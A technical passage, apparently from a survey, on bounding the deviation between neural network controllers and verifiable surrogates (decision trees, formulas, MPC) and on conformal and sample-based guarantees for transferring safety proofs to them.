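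where θ is the angle from upright and ω is the angular velocity. The simulator clips the torque to between −2 and 2. When the pendulum passes through horizontal, cos θ changes sign, and at almost any speed the torque jumps from one limit to the other. The deviation from any continuous network is then at least 2. A surrogate that always output zero would do no worse.

### Bounding the deviation leaf by leaf

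Within a single leaf, the tree's action is a constant c, so only the network varies. The engineer runs a network verifier on the leaf's box to find a lower bound m and an upper bound M on the network's action there. The deviation in leaf ℓ is then at most

ε_ℓ = max(M − c, c − m).

The largest ε_ℓ bounds the deviation on every leaf. The engineer can also keep the separate bounds and check, for each leaf, that F(x, c + e, w) is in S for every state x of S in that leaf, every w in W and every |e| ≤ ε_ℓ. This check is enough for the transfer theorem's induction, as it is with separate bounds for polynomial cells.

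For any c, M − c and c − m add up to M − m, so the larger of the two is at least (M − m)/2. The worst-case error of a constant leaf is therefore at least half the network's variation over the leaf, and it equals half only when c is the midpoint of m and M.

Standard training fits a tree by mean squared error, which gives each leaf the average of the recorded actions rather than the midpoint. Suppose the network outputs 0 on most of a leaf and −1 on about a tenth of it. The average is about −0.1, so the worst deviation is about 0.9, while the midpoint, −0.5, would reduce it to 0.5. An engineer who has already computed m and M can switch to the midpoint without further queries, but must then verify the altered tree.

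### Paying for the error twice

The plant is again x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1 and the safe set |x| ≤ 1. This time the network computes −0.7x, and the surrogate is a tree that divides the safe set into equal leaves of width d. The network's action changes by 0.7d across each leaf, so if each leaf uses the network's action at its midpoint, the tree and the network differ by at most ε = 0.35d.

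The hardest state to keep safe is the edge, x = 1. Its leaf runs from 1 − d to 1 and has the action −0.7 + 0.35d. With the worst gust and the worst deviation, the next state is

1.2 − 0.7 + 0.35d + 0.1 + 0.35d = 0.6 + 0.7d,

which must be at most 1.

| Leaves | ε | Furthest state under the tree | Furthest state in the inflated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.233 | 0.833 | 1.067 |
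| 4 | 0.175 | 0.775 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.088 | 0.688 | 0.775 |

The tree is safe with two leaves, but the proof covers the network only when the tree has at least four. Even so, the plant never goes beyond 0.6 under the network's control.

The error of 0.35d counts twice. At the edge, the tree pushes the plant towards the centre by 0.35d less than the network does. The inflated test then allows for the network pushing 0.35d less than the tree. The network's deviation from the tree at x = 1 is actually towards the centre and cancels the tree's error exactly, but ε measures only the deviation's size.

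Changing the leaf's action wouldn't help. With the midpoint action, the test allows every action from m to M at every state in the leaf. This is the same as discarding the tree's actions and replacing the network with its range on each box. So a tree with constant leaves helps the proof only through its choice of boxes.

Choosing the boxes better can reduce the number of leaves needed. Suppose the splits are at −0.43 and 0.43. On the right-hand leaf, the network's actions lie between −0.7 and −0.301, so the test at x = 1 gives 1.2 − 0.301 + 0.1 = 0.999. The middle leaf is wider and has a larger deviation, but its states are further from the edge, and the test there gives 0.917. A tree with three leaves now passes. It would fail with a single ε for the whole tree, because the middle leaf's deviation of 0.301 would raise the test result at the edge to 1.10.

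### More state variables

The number of leaves grows quickly with dimension. Suppose the network's action changes by 0.7 for each unit of change in any of n state variables, and the proof allows a deviation of 0.175, as with the four equal leaves above. Over a box, the network's action varies by 0.7 times the sum of the side lengths, so the sides can add up to at most 0.5. The largest such box is a cube of side 0.5/n. Any tree that compares one variable at a time therefore needs at least (4n)ⁿ leaves to cover a cube of side 2. That is 4 leaves for one variable, 64 for two, 65,536 for four and about 191 million for six.

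Distilled trees are far smaller. Schilling and colleagues verified a quadrotor tree with six state variables and 177 nodes, 89 of which are leaves. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees have 50 input features and about 1,801 leaves at depth 15. Each of those leaves restricts at most 15 features, so the other 35 or more can take any value. A network that depends on many of its inputs could vary greatly over such a leaf. Trees work best for transfer when the network depends on a few variables or is nearly constant over large regions.

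### Linear leaves

Each leaf can hold a linear function of the state instead of a constant. In the running example, one linear leaf reproduces −0.7x exactly, and the inflated test gives 0.6, the same as the network.

For a smooth network with one input and a second derivative of at most H, the best linear function on a leaf of width d has an error of at most Hd²/16. Halving the leaf's width divides this bound by four, but only halves the bound for a constant leaf. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so a linear leaf has an error only if it contains a kink where two pieces meet. If the slope changes by Δ at a kink in the middle of the leaf, the smallest possible error is Δd/8.

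With several state variables, the kinks usually run diagonally, and a tree that compares one variable at a time can only follow them with a staircase of small boxes. Linear leaves also make both computations harder. The verifier must again treat f(x) − g(x) as one function to bound the deviation, and the closed-loop proof must account for how the action varies with the state within a leaf. Accounting for this variation is easy for a linear plant, because the closed loop is linear in each leaf.

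### When the actions come from a list

When a network with a fixed list of actions chooses a different action from its surrogate, the deviation is the full difference between the two actions, no matter how close their scores were.

Suppose the plant in the running example accepts only the actions −0.4 and 0.4. The tree chooses −0.4 when x is positive and 0.4 otherwise, while the network switches at x = 0.1. The controllers disagree only between 0 and 0.1, but their actions differ by 0.8 there, so ε is 0.8. The inflated test adds ε even at x = 1, where they agree, so it gives 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.7 and fails.

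The test still fails if the disagreement region gets its own leaf. The tree's action in that leaf is −0.4, so a deviation of up to 0.8 allows any action from −1.2 to 0.4. The proof fails because an action of −1.2 could push the plant from 0 to −1.3, even though the network can't take that action.

It is better to let the verified tree take either action wherever the verifier hasn't proved that the network and the tree agree. Let U(x) be the set of actions allowed at x. If F(x, u, w) is in S for every x in S, every u in U(x) and every w in W, then any network whose action is always in U(x) keeps the plant in S. The proof is the same induction as before, without a norm.

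In the example, both actions are allowed between 0 and 0.1. From there the plant can reach at most 0.12 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.62, so the test passes. At x = 1 only −0.4 is allowed, and the plant reaches at most 0.9. The proof would still succeed if both actions were allowed throughout |x| ≤ 0.41, so the network could switch anywhere in that interval, any number of times.

To find where the controllers agree, the engineer takes a leaf with action a and uses a network verifier to try to prove that a scores higher than every other action throughout the leaf's box. If the proof fails for some action b, the engineer either also allows b on that box or splits the box and tries again. The proof always fails on a box that contains a point where a and b score equally, so a layer of undecided boxes remains around the network's switching boundary. With n state variables, halving the thickness of this layer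 takes roughly 2ⁿ⁻¹ times as many boxes.

### What either-action regions cost the verifier

For an invariant set, this takes little extra computation, because the verifier checks one step from each box and each additional allowed action adds one check.

Reachable sets take more computation. Schilling and colleagues follow a tree by cutting the current set along the leaf boundaries and moving each part with its leaf's action. With ℓ leaves, this can produce up to ℓᵏ sets after k steps. For the quadrotor tree and its 30 control cycles, that limit is above 10⁵⁸, but the proof took minutes because most sets lay within a single leaf.

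Their algorithm can handle disagreement regions without a new correctness proof, because it only requires that the sets assigned to each action together contain all the states where the controller takes that action. These sets may overlap, so the engineer can assign an undecided region to both actions, and the result will enclose the network's reachable states.

But a disagreement region sends the whole set in both directions, whereas an ordinary split sends each part of the set in only one. A set that stays in such regions for ten steps can produce 1,024 copies. This is a serious problem for balancing tasks, where the controller often switches between pushing left and right, so the state keeps returning to the switching boundary. On cart-pole, frequent switching already causes much of the difficulty in verifying a tree by itself.

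### Turning the network into a tree exactly

No disagreement remains if the tree computes the same function as the network. Chang and colleagues construct such a tree for a ReLU network that scores a list of actions and chooses the highest. They start with one node containing every state and apply these rules until only leaves remain:

1. If a neuron is on for some of the node's states and off for others, split the node where that neuron switches.
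2. Once every neuron is either on or off throughout the node, all the scores are linear functions of the state. If different actions win in different parts of the node, split it where their scores are equal.
3. If the same action wins everywhere in the node, make it a leaf with that action.

In their small example, the network has two inputs and one hidden neuron, which outputs max(0, x₁). The scores of the three actions are 0.001, 0 and max(0, x₁). The first rule splits the states at x₁ = 0. On the negative side, the first action has the highest score. On the positive side, the second rule splits the states again at x₁ = 0.001, above which the third action has the highest score. The resulting tree has three leaves, two of which have the same action.

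The algorithm uses linear programs to check whether each side of a proposed split contains any states, and it omits empty branches. Without this pruning, 128 neurons could generate 2¹²⁸ on-off patterns. The tree-size theorem limits growth to a polynomial in the width of the hidden layers, but the exponent is the number of state variables times the number of hidden layers. For two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, the bound is about 17 million leaves with two state variables and three actions, and 922 billion with four state variables and two actions. The actual trees can be much smaller. Every conversion in the experiments took less than 60 seconds, including one for a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

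The speed-ups of up to 21 times on mountain car and up to two times on cart-pole came from enclosing the reachable states in a new rectangle every step or two. In mountain car, an underpowered car must climb out of a valley within 200 steps; the cart-pole run lasted 25 steps. Chang and colleagues also tried encoding the entire run as one logical problem, which avoids the errors that build up from repeated enclosure. On mountain car, this took over 60,000 seconds beyond 38 steps for a network with a single hidden neuron, and beyond 64 steps for the equivalent three-leaf tree. On cart-pole, neither kind of controller finished within that time beyond ten steps. Following the plant through many steps was the bottleneck, even with a tiny tree and no deviation.

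Exact trees also test weighted sums of the state variables, so their leaves are general polyhedra. The fastest tree verifiers rely on box-shaped leaves, because they can compute the overlap of two boxes exactly and quickly. An engineer must therefore choose between a tree that doesn't deviate from the network and one whose leaves are easier to verify.

### Formulas that fail where the network succeeds

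A simple surrogate can also be a worse controller than the network it imitates. Cyranka and colleagues trained a deep network to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there, then fitted short formulas and a ten-neuron network to its recorded actions. The deep network's average return was −149, where zero is the best possible. A formula fitted only to its actions averaged −1,061. Tuning the coefficients to maximise reward then raised the returns of two nine-operation formulas to −207 and −165.

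This tuning is a problem for transferring a proof because it doesn't keep the formula close to the network. The tuned formula may earn more reward but have a larger deviation from the network.

The formulas also depended heavily on details of the simulator. When Cyranka and colleagues changed the numerical method for computing the pendulum's motion but kept the time step the same, the formulas' returns fell to −604 and −659. The ten-neuron network's return fell from −157 to −304, while the deep network's rose slightly to −138. Cyranka and colleagues also searched for the worst starting states in the original simulator. Over 1,000 steps, the worst return was −9,870 for a nine-operation formula, −927 for the ten-neuron network and −426 for the deep network.

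Some of these failures last forever. A proof using interval arithmetic, which accounts for every rounding error, shows that one of the formulas has a periodic orbit in the original simulator, where the pendulum repeats the same motion without ever settling upright. A search found no stable orbit of this kind for the deep network. An engineer therefore couldn't use that formula to prove that the network always brings the pendulum upright, even if it does.

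Cyranka and colleagues conclude that controllers with more parameters are more robust. Their results on a second task, swinging up a pole on a cart, support this less clearly. The deep network had proven periodic orbits there too, though they stayed close to upright. With the original simulator's time step but a different numerical method, the worst run of a 25-neuron network had a total penalty of about 2.7 million, compared with about 41,000 for a 21-operation formula. Two benchmarks are also a small basis for a general rule about size.

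### Verifying tree policies in 2026

VESPA, a tool by König and colleagues, verifies decision-tree controllers by tracking boxes of states. For cart-pole, it starts with a box in which all four state variables are within 0.05 of zero. At each step, it cuts the current boxes along the tree's leaf boundaries, which introduces no error, and uses interval arithmetic to compute where each leaf's action takes its piece. It discards any piece that lies inside another piece with the same action, and stops if a piece leaves the safe set. The interval arithmetic enlarges a typical box by at most 0.02% of its width per step. This enlargement matters more when it pushes a box into a neighbouring leaf, because the verifier must then follow an additional action.

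If the proof fails, VESPA traces the failing boxes back ten steps and retrains the tree, starting half the training episodes from those earlier states. This raised the mean number of verified cart-pole steps from 63.8 to at least 85.1 in two rounds. The same loop without the failing boxes needed ten rounds to get that far. Most runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory. The trees' mean return fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. On a version of mountain car with continuous actions, 53 of 60 VESPA runs produced a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every permitted starting position.

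König and colleagues also checked 21 cart-pole trees that they had extracted from networks with VIPER. None passed verification for 200 steps, and for 20 of them they found real failures by simulating from 100 million random starting states. One tree failed from only 12 of those states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01% chance of revealing the problem. All three high-scoring trees passed a check over ten steps, the horizon Bastani and colleagues used for their own cart-pole tree.

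VESPA verifies the tree that will run on the machine, but an engineer could adapt its method to transfer a proof. For continuous actions, they would replace each leaf's action c with the interval from c − ε_ℓ to c + ε_ℓ, which interval arithmetic can handle directly. For discrete actions, they would copy each undecided piece once for every allowed action, which would add to the memory problem. Retraining the tree would also change its deviation from the network, so they would have to recompute the bounds after every round.

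Local repairs would reduce that work. Kresse and colleagues repair controllers that are constant on boxes. When verification fails, their method searches backwards for an earlier step at which a different action would have avoided the failure, then changes the action only in the affected boxes. If the controller were a surrogate for a network, the engineer would need to recompute the deviation only on those boxes. Kresse and colleagues do not need this step because their learned controllers are already constant on boxes and they verify the repaired controller directly.

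## Deviation bounds estimated from samples

A controller that steers by camera may receive an image of 64 × 64 pixels, or 4,096 numbers. Most combinations of those numbers are random noise that no camera would record, so a worst-case deviation over all of them would be useless. The engineer needs the deviation on the images the camera takes at the plant's possible states, but usually has no formula for how a state becomes an image. Without one, a verifier can't treat f(x) − g(x) as a function of the state. The engineer can still run the system, record how much the two controllers differ, and estimate a bound that holds with a stated probability.

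### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a sample of past errors into a limit on the next one. It works for any distribution of errors, as long as the same random process produces all of them independently. For a network and its surrogate, the steps are:

1. Choose a distribution of starting states, such as the uniform distribution on a region.
2. Draw k starting states from it and run the network from each for a fixed time.
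3. Give each run a score, the largest |f(x) − g(x)| at any state the run visits.
4. Sort the scores and take the r-th smallest as the bound, where r is (k + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the acceptable probability of failure.

With 60 runs and α = 0.05, (k + 1)(1 − α) is 57.95, which is rounded up to 58, so the bound is the 58th smallest score. If the three largest scores are 0.08, 0.11 and 0.30, the bound is 0.08, even though two of the 60 runs exceeded it and one of those scored almost four times as high.

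If a 61st run comes from the same process as the first 60, its score is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the combined ranking. The score is within the bound if it takes one of the first 58 places, which has a probability of 58/61, or 95.1%. With fewer than 19 runs, r is larger than k and the method gives no finite bound at the 95% level.

The transfer theorem applies to single runs, because its induction uses the deviation only at states the plant visits. A run whose score is at most ε therefore stays in any set that is robust invariant for deviations up to ε. In the one-dimensional example x⁺ = 0.5x + e + w, a bound of 0.08 gives the interval |x| ≤ 0.36. If the 60 runs started at random in this interval, a new run that starts the same way stays there with probability at least 95%. The new run must last no longer than the others, and its gusts must come from the same random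 process.

### Distilling an image-based controller

*Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to transfer proofs from surrogate controllers to neural networks that use images for control. The networks have 10 or 12 convolutional layers and receive a 64 × 64 image and some of the plant's velocities. The surrogates have two layers of 20 neurons and receive the plant's state directly.

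The method assumes that a given state always produces the same image. It also requires a test facility where extra sensors or human annotators can match each image to the true state. Earlier work replaced the camera with a model. Some researchers trained a generative network to produce the images, which makes the proof depend on how realistic those images are. Others derived the pixels from an exact mathematical model, a derivation they would have to repeat for every new system.

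Geng and colleagues train each surrogate to have a small imitation error and a small Lipschitz constant, because a smaller constant usually gives tighter reachable sets. When a training step can improve both, it follows the direction midway between their gradients. When the gradients conflict, the step reduces the imitation error in a direction that, to a first approximation, leaves the Lipschitz constant unchanged.

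A verifier called POLAR then computes the surrogate's tube, and conformal prediction determines how much to inflate it. Geng and colleagues tried two versions:

- In the trajectory version, the score is the largest distance between the network's state and the surrogate's at the same time, when both start from the same state. They widen the finished tube by the resulting bound.
- In the action version, the score is the largest difference between the two controllers' actions. They widen the surrogate's range of actions by the bound at every step, before computing where the plant goes next.

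The formal definition of the action score compares the network's action on its own trajectory with the surrogate's action on a different trajectory. But the pseudocode evaluates both controllers at the network's state, as the transfer theorem requires.

Geng and colleagues retrain the surrogate if verification fails for starting states from which the network succeeds in simulation. When the conformal bound is above a chosen limit, they split the region at the midpoint of each state variable's range, halve the permitted imitation error and train a surrogate for each part. When the bound is small enough but the tube still fails the test, they halve the permitted Lipschitz constant. This usually tightens the tube but can worsen the imitation, so the conformal bound may rise again.

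The final bound should come from new runs drawn after the last round of retraining. Recalibrating until a bound falls below the limit, and then keeping that bound, favours lucky samples.

### Results on three benchmarks

Geng and colleagues tested whether the plant is in a goal set at the last step. The pendulum's angle must be between 0 and 0.35 after 30 steps, the mountain car must be past position 0.45 after 60, and the cart-pole's position and angle must be within set limits after 20. They divided the starting states into small cells (40,000 for the pendulum) and counted a cell as truly safe if ten simulated runs from it all ended in the goal set. For the conformal bounds, they used larger regions (64 squares for the pendulum) with 60 runs in each.

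The table shows the percentage of truly safe cells that each method certified. The methods with several surrogates used four for the pendulum and the cart-pole, and ten for the mountain car. The baseline applies conformal prediction to the network directly, using the same data and regions.

| Benchmark | Baseline without surrogate | Action, one surrogate | Action, several | Trajectory, one surrogate | Trajectory, several |
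|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6 | 6.0 | 40.5 | 46.6 | 79.4 |
| Mountain car | 46.9 | 10.5 | 26.6 | 72.2 | 72.1 |
| Cart-pole | 67.0 | 65.5 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 74.5 |

The action version has to allow for the largest deviation in the most harmful direction at every step. The trajectory version measures where the plant ends up after feedback has corrected some of the error. Geng and colleagues attribute the action version's poor results with one surrogate to loose bounds, since a single small network can't closely match the image-based controller's actions over the whole starting set.

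At least 96.2% of the cells that each method certified were truly safe, above the 95% minimum that Geng and colleagues had set. Verification took about six hours per benchmark for either version.

### What the 95% covers

A conformal bound applies to one new run from a random starting state. It doesn't imply the stronger result that Geng and colleagues claim in their theorems, that with a probability of at least 95% the inflated tube contains the network's entire reachable tube from every starting state in the region.

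Suppose the plant is x⁺ = x + u and the starting state is uniform between 0 and 1. The surrogate u = −x moves every state to zero, while the network always outputs zero and so leaves every state where it is. The trajectory score of a run is then its starting position. The 58th smallest of 60 scores is a number q below 1, so the inflated set after one step is [−q, q]. The network's reachable set is [0, 1], which never fits inside the inflated set. The theorem gives a probability of at least 95% that it does fit, even though the true probability is zero and only the individual runs stay in the inflated set about 95% of the time.

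The failures may also cluster. Each of the pendulum's 64 squares contains 625 cells, so a bound that fails for 5% of a square could fail throughout 31 cells. If the verifier certified only 62 cells in that square, half of them could be unsafe. The conformal bound therefore doesn't guarantee the high share of correct certificates seen in the experiments.

The number of regions matters too. In an earlier version of the paper, the confidence in the whole set of certified states was (1 − α)ⁿ, where n was the number of regions verified separately. With the pendulum's 40,000 cells, this would be about 10⁻⁸⁹¹. The revised theorem has 1 − α with no exponent. The correct value depends on the claim:

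- For one start drawn at random from the whole starting set, the confidence is 95%, because averaging over the regions doesn't lower it.
- For 64 starts, one from each square, the probability that all of them stay within their bounds is about 0.95⁶⁴, or 4%. The exponent is 64 because cells in the same square share a bound.
- For every state in every square, the conformal argument gives no confidence level at all.

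To raise the 4% to 95%, the engineer could allow each square a failure probability of 0.05/64. A finite bound at that level takes at least 1,279 runs per square, or 81,856 in total, compared with the 3,840 that Geng and colleagues used.

The 95% coverage is also an average over possible sets of 60 calibration runs. If the scores vary continuously, about 42% of such sets give a bound that covers fewer than 95% of starts, and about 5% give one that covers fewer than 90%. Across the pendulum's 64 squares, one would expect about 27 bounds to cover fewer than 95% of starts, including three that cover fewer than 90%.

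The largest of the 60 scores gives a firmer guarantee than the 58th smallest. If the engineer uses it as the bound, they can be 95.4% confident that it covers at least 95% of starts. It covers less than 95% only if all 60 scores fall below the 95th percentile of scores over all starts, which has a probability of at most 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. In the one-dimensional example, using the largest score raises ε from 0.08 to 0.30 and the radius of the invariant interval from 0.36 to 0.8, but the interval still lies inside the safe set.

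### When the runs change

A conformal bound can fail if the distribution of starting states changes after calibration. Suppose an engineer calibrates with uniform starts over a square, but in use the plant always starts in one corner covering a tenth of the area. Each state in that corner is then ten times as likely as it was in calibration, so the probability of exceeding the bound could rise from 5% to as much as 50%. If the corner covered a twentieth of the area, every run could exceed the bound. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on independent samples from a fixed distribution and is weaker than an exhaustive proof.

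They also tested an imperfect link between states and images by adding random noise to the state before generating each image. For the pendulum, the share of truly safe cells that the trajectory version certified with four surrogates fell from 79% to 67% when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, and to 53% when it was 0.1. Almost every certified cell was still truly safe.

Changing the controller changes the states that the plant visits, so a bound calibrated before the change may no longer apply. This problem arises when an engineer calibrates on the surrogate's runs and then installs the network, or retrains the network after calibration. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the engineer uses the bound to design the next controller. Its score is the error of a plant model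 rather than the deviation between two controllers, but the statistics are the same.

In their example, the model is ẋ = u but the real plant is ẋ = −(1 + x)u, so the plant moves in the opposite direction to the one the model predicts. States with x ≥ 0 are safe, and each run starts at a point drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The calibration controller always outputs −0.3, which moves the real plant to the right, so every run is safe. With two-second runs and α = 0.1, the bound on the model error is about 1.34.

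The new controller must satisfy a barrier condition under the model with an error margin of 1.34. When the initial state is between 0 and 1, it outputs at least 0.84 to keep the modelled state away from zero. This output pushes the real plant in the opposite direction, and every run leaves the safe set within 1.2 seconds. The bound held for 90% of runs under the old controller but holds for none under the new one. A larger margin makes the new controller push harder in the wrong direction.

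Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' remedy is to add an allowance for the change of controller. If q is the conformal bound under the old controller and M is the most that any run's score can rise when the new one replaces it, the new margin r must satisfy

r ≥ q + M.

M itself depends on r, because the margin determines the new controller. Suppose a change in the margin can raise the score by at most κ times as much, with κ below 1. If q is at least the old margin r₀, the smallest valid choice is

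r = (q − κr₀)/(1 − κ).

With r₀ = 0.4, q = 0.5 and κ = 0.2, the new margin is 0.525. The engineer then collects runs under the new controller and repeats the calculation. If κ is below one third, the margins settle near a fixed value, apart from sampling error.

The weakness of this method is κ, which comes from Grönwall's inequality and grows exponentially with the length of the run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the growth from data when the formula is too conservative, though this lowers confidence somewhat. Their guarantee accounts separately for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative calibration sample, as taking the largest score does. Their general formula requires at least 600 runs for 95% confidence of covering 95% of starts, while taking the largest score requires 59.

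After retraining a network, an engineer could use the same kind of allowance to keep the old deviation bound if they have a limit on how much the retraining can raise any run's score. If the simulation is short, collecting new runs is probably easier.

### Sampling the network without a surrogate

Each calibration run shows whether the network kept the plant safe. If all 60 runs from a region are safe, the engineer can be 95.4% confident that the network fails from fewer than 5% of starts there. This estimate requires no surrogate, verifier or model of the plant, and it covers the same random starts as the conformal bound on the deviation. An engineer who only wants the failure rate for a fixed region and distribution should therefore sample the network directly.

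There is related research on image classifiers. A classifier is globally robust if small changes to an input don't change its answer wherever it is sufficiently confident. In *Distillation Based Robustness Verification with PAC Guarantees*, Indri, Blohm and colleagues (2024) tried to transfer this property from a small student network to the larger teacher network that trained it. Because ordinary distillation can lose robustness, they also aligned the two networks' gradients, which describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the input.

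Indri and colleagues assume that a verifier can prove the student globally robust, and derive how many samples the distillation needs for a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee about the teacher. Such a guarantee allows for an unlucky sample and for a small fraction of inputs where the property doesn't hold. The student is the surrogate here, and its proof is exhaustive, but the result for the teacher is still statistical.

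A year later, four of the same researchers presented a method without a student model in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025). The method draws inputs at random and measures the network's confidence on each input and the distance from that input to the nearest one that gets a different answer. An input is a counterexample if its confidence is at least κ and its distance is below ρ.

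The number of samples they need doesn't depend on the size of the image or the network, because the guarantee involves only those two numbers. By their formula, about 1,060 samples are enough to be 95% confident that, for every choice of κ and ρ at once, if the sample contains no counterexample, fewer than 5% of all inputs are counterexamples. Blohm and colleagues note that earlier methods for certifying global robustness, including the one with a student, work only for networks with hundreds of parameters.

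The method still needs a way to measure the distance from each sampled input to the nearest input with a different answer. Exact verifiers are slow on large networks. Adversarial attacks, which search for a nearby input with a different answer, are faster but may miss the nearest one. The guarantee then covers only what the attack can find, so the network may be less robust than the guarantee suggests.

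The best argument for a surrogate is that it gives separate results for nearby starting states. In the pendulum experiment, 60 runs in a square of 625 cells leave at least 565 cells with no run. Direct sampling can estimate the failure rate for the whole square, but it gives little information about any one cell. The surrogate's tube can be computed for every cell, and the samples are needed only to estimate a single inflation amount for the whole square.

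This may be why the trajectory version with several surrogates certified more truly safe cells than the baseline on all three benchmarks, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. The action version with several surrogates did worse than the baseline on two of the three. A surrogate therefore helps only if its inflated tube is tight enough. Even then, the 95% applies to the square as a whole, not to each certified cell.

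An engineer can also use one deviation bound to answer several safety questions. A run that stays in the inflated tube avoids every obstacle outside the tube, so the engineer can try different obstacle positions without recalibrating, provided that the controllers don't react to the obstacles. With direct sampling, an engineer who tries many positions on the same 60 runs has to correct for the number of attempts, because all the runs may have avoided one of those positions by luck.

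The surrogate can also help after deployment if sensors measure the plant's state accurately. At every step, the machine can compute both controllers' actions and check whether they differ by more than ε. If the plant started in an invariant set verified for deviations up to ε, and the difference never exceeds ε, the transfer theorem gives a safety guarantee that isn't probabilistic. When the difference does exceed ε, the machine can apply the surrogate's action instead. A record of 60 safe runs provides no such check. However, the surrogate can't run without the state, and many engineers use cameras because they can't measure the state directly.

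## Fixing the margin first and fitting the network to it

In most of the methods so far, the engineer starts with a finished network, bounds its deviation from a surrogate and checks whether the surrogate's proof has enough margin. The engineer can instead choose a tolerance ε first, design a surrogate that stays safe when every action is off by up to ε, and train a network to imitate it until the deviation is below ε. Both approaches require the deviation to be at most the tolerance. If it is larger, the engineer can still change the surrogate in the first approach and the network in the second.

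A larger error tolerance ε makes the network easier to train but narrows the choice of controllers. Take the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.1 and an actuator that accepts only inputs between −1 and 1. A controller u = −kx keeps the state in |x| ≤ 1 despite network errors of up to ε if 1.2 − k + ε + 0.1 ≤ 1, so k must be at least 0.3 + ε. The network's action may exceed the controller's by ε and must still fit the actuator's range, so k can be at most 1 − ε. No k meets both conditions if ε is above 0.35. If the hardware clips excessive inputs, k can be as large as 1, and ε can rise to 0.7.

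### Planning inside shrinking constraints

Much of the work that fixes the margin first uses model predictive control (MPC) as the surrogate. At every step, an MPC measures the state and uses a model of the plant to search for the next N inputs that minimize an objective function while keeping the N predicted states within the constraints. It applies only the first input, then repeats the search from the next measured state. The last predicted state must lie in a terminal set, a region where a simple known controller keeps the plant safe. If the plant moves exactly as predicted, the rest of the old plan plus one action from the simple controller is a valid plan at the next step, so an MPC that finds a plan at the start can find one at every later step.

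This argument fails when the input has errors. The old plan may run along the edge of the safe set, and a plant that starts the next step slightly off course could leave the set by following it. The designer therefore tightens the constraints, more so for later steps. The state predicted n steps ahead must lie in X ⊖ W_n, where X is the set of permitted states and W_n contains every error that could build up in n steps.

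### A chosen tolerance and a statistical test

*Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) gives an early and complete version of this procedure for nonlinear plants. Its example is a simulated chemical reactor whose state variables are temperature and concentration, with a coolant flow between 0 and 2. The controller has to act every 0.1 seconds, but solving the optimisation problem took 0.71 seconds on average. The network that replaced the optimisation needed 3 milliseconds.

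They designed the MPC to tolerate an input error of 0.0051, about a quarter of one per cent of the flow's range. Its plans reach 180 steps ahead, and the permitted range of each state variable k steps ahead shrinks by the fraction

0.0022(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r), with r = 0.9956.

The factor r is below 1 because the calculation assumes feedback slowly pulls neighbouring trajectories together. The tightening removes about 27% of each range by the end of the plan, and would never remove much more than half, however long the plan. On the same problem, an older method based on Lipschitz constants would have tolerated an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹. Over 180 steps, growth by a factor of 1.7 per step would multiply an error by more than 10⁴¹.

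Hertneck and colleagues solved the MPC problem at 1.6 million states and trained a network with hidden layers of 2, 50 and 50 neurons on the solutions. They then ran the network from random starting states until it reached the terminal set. They counted a run as a success if the network's output stayed within 0.0051 of the MPC's at every state along the way, and 99.87% of 34,980 runs succeeded.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of successes in p independent runs differs from the true probability of success by t or more with a probability of at most 2e^(−2pt²). For 34,980 runs and a 1% chance of error, t is 0.0087, which puts the true probability at about 99% or more. Hertneck and colleagues conclude with 99% confidence that the network is stable and safe from at least 99% of random starts. This estimate is cautious because a run may still be safe if the network briefly exceeds the tolerance.

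The whole procedure took roughly 500 hours on a four-core PC. An exact binomial calculation would have needed far fewer test runs. If at most three of 1,001 runs exceed the tolerance, the engineer can make the same claim with the same confidence, and a network as accurate as this one would pass that test about 96% of the time.

The published procedure also has a statistical weakness. If the test fails, the engineer adds more runs and tests again, and each new test is another chance to pass by luck. The 99% confidence applies only to a single test whose size the engineer fixed in advance.

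### Replacing the test with a covering of samples

*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) replaces the statistical test with the covering formula, which bounds the deviation by ε_D + (L_f + L_g)δ. Here ε_D is the largest error allowed at the training samples, L_f and L_g are the Lipschitz constants of the network and the MPC, and δ is the greatest distance allowed between any state and its nearest training sample. Alsmeier et al. fix the tolerance ε first and then choose δ so that the bound is at most ε.

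Their tightening sets don't assume any feedback. Let L_x and L_u be the plant's Lipschitz constants in the state and the input, and let ν be a limit on the noise. The same kind of geometric series that bounded the distance between two trajectories then gives

W_n = {e : |e| ≤ (L_u ε + ν)(L_xⁿ − 1)/(L_x − 1)}.

The main example is a simulated reactor whose state variables are the concentrations of four substances. Each must stay between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre. Every half minute, the controller sets the concentration of one substance in the feed between 1.00 and 1.50, planning ten steps ahead. The tolerance is 0.05, a tenth of the input range.

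With L_x = 1.11, L_u = 0.05 and ν = 0.001, the error can reach 0.0035 after one step and 0.0496 after nine. The last tightened constraint therefore removes about 0.05 from each end of a range 0.4 wide, a quarter of the range in total. The network's deviation accounts for 0.035 of the 0.05, and the noise accounts for the rest.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Tolerance ε | 0.05 |
| Permitted error at the samples, ε_D | 0.01 |
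| Lipschitz constant of the MPC (estimated) | 3.15 |
| Limit on the network's Lipschitz constant | 3.5 |
| Greatest distance to a sample, δ | 0.0060 |
| Number of samples | 6,417,883 |
| Largest error at the samples after training | 0.0014 |
| Largest error in closed-loop simulations | 0.00086 |

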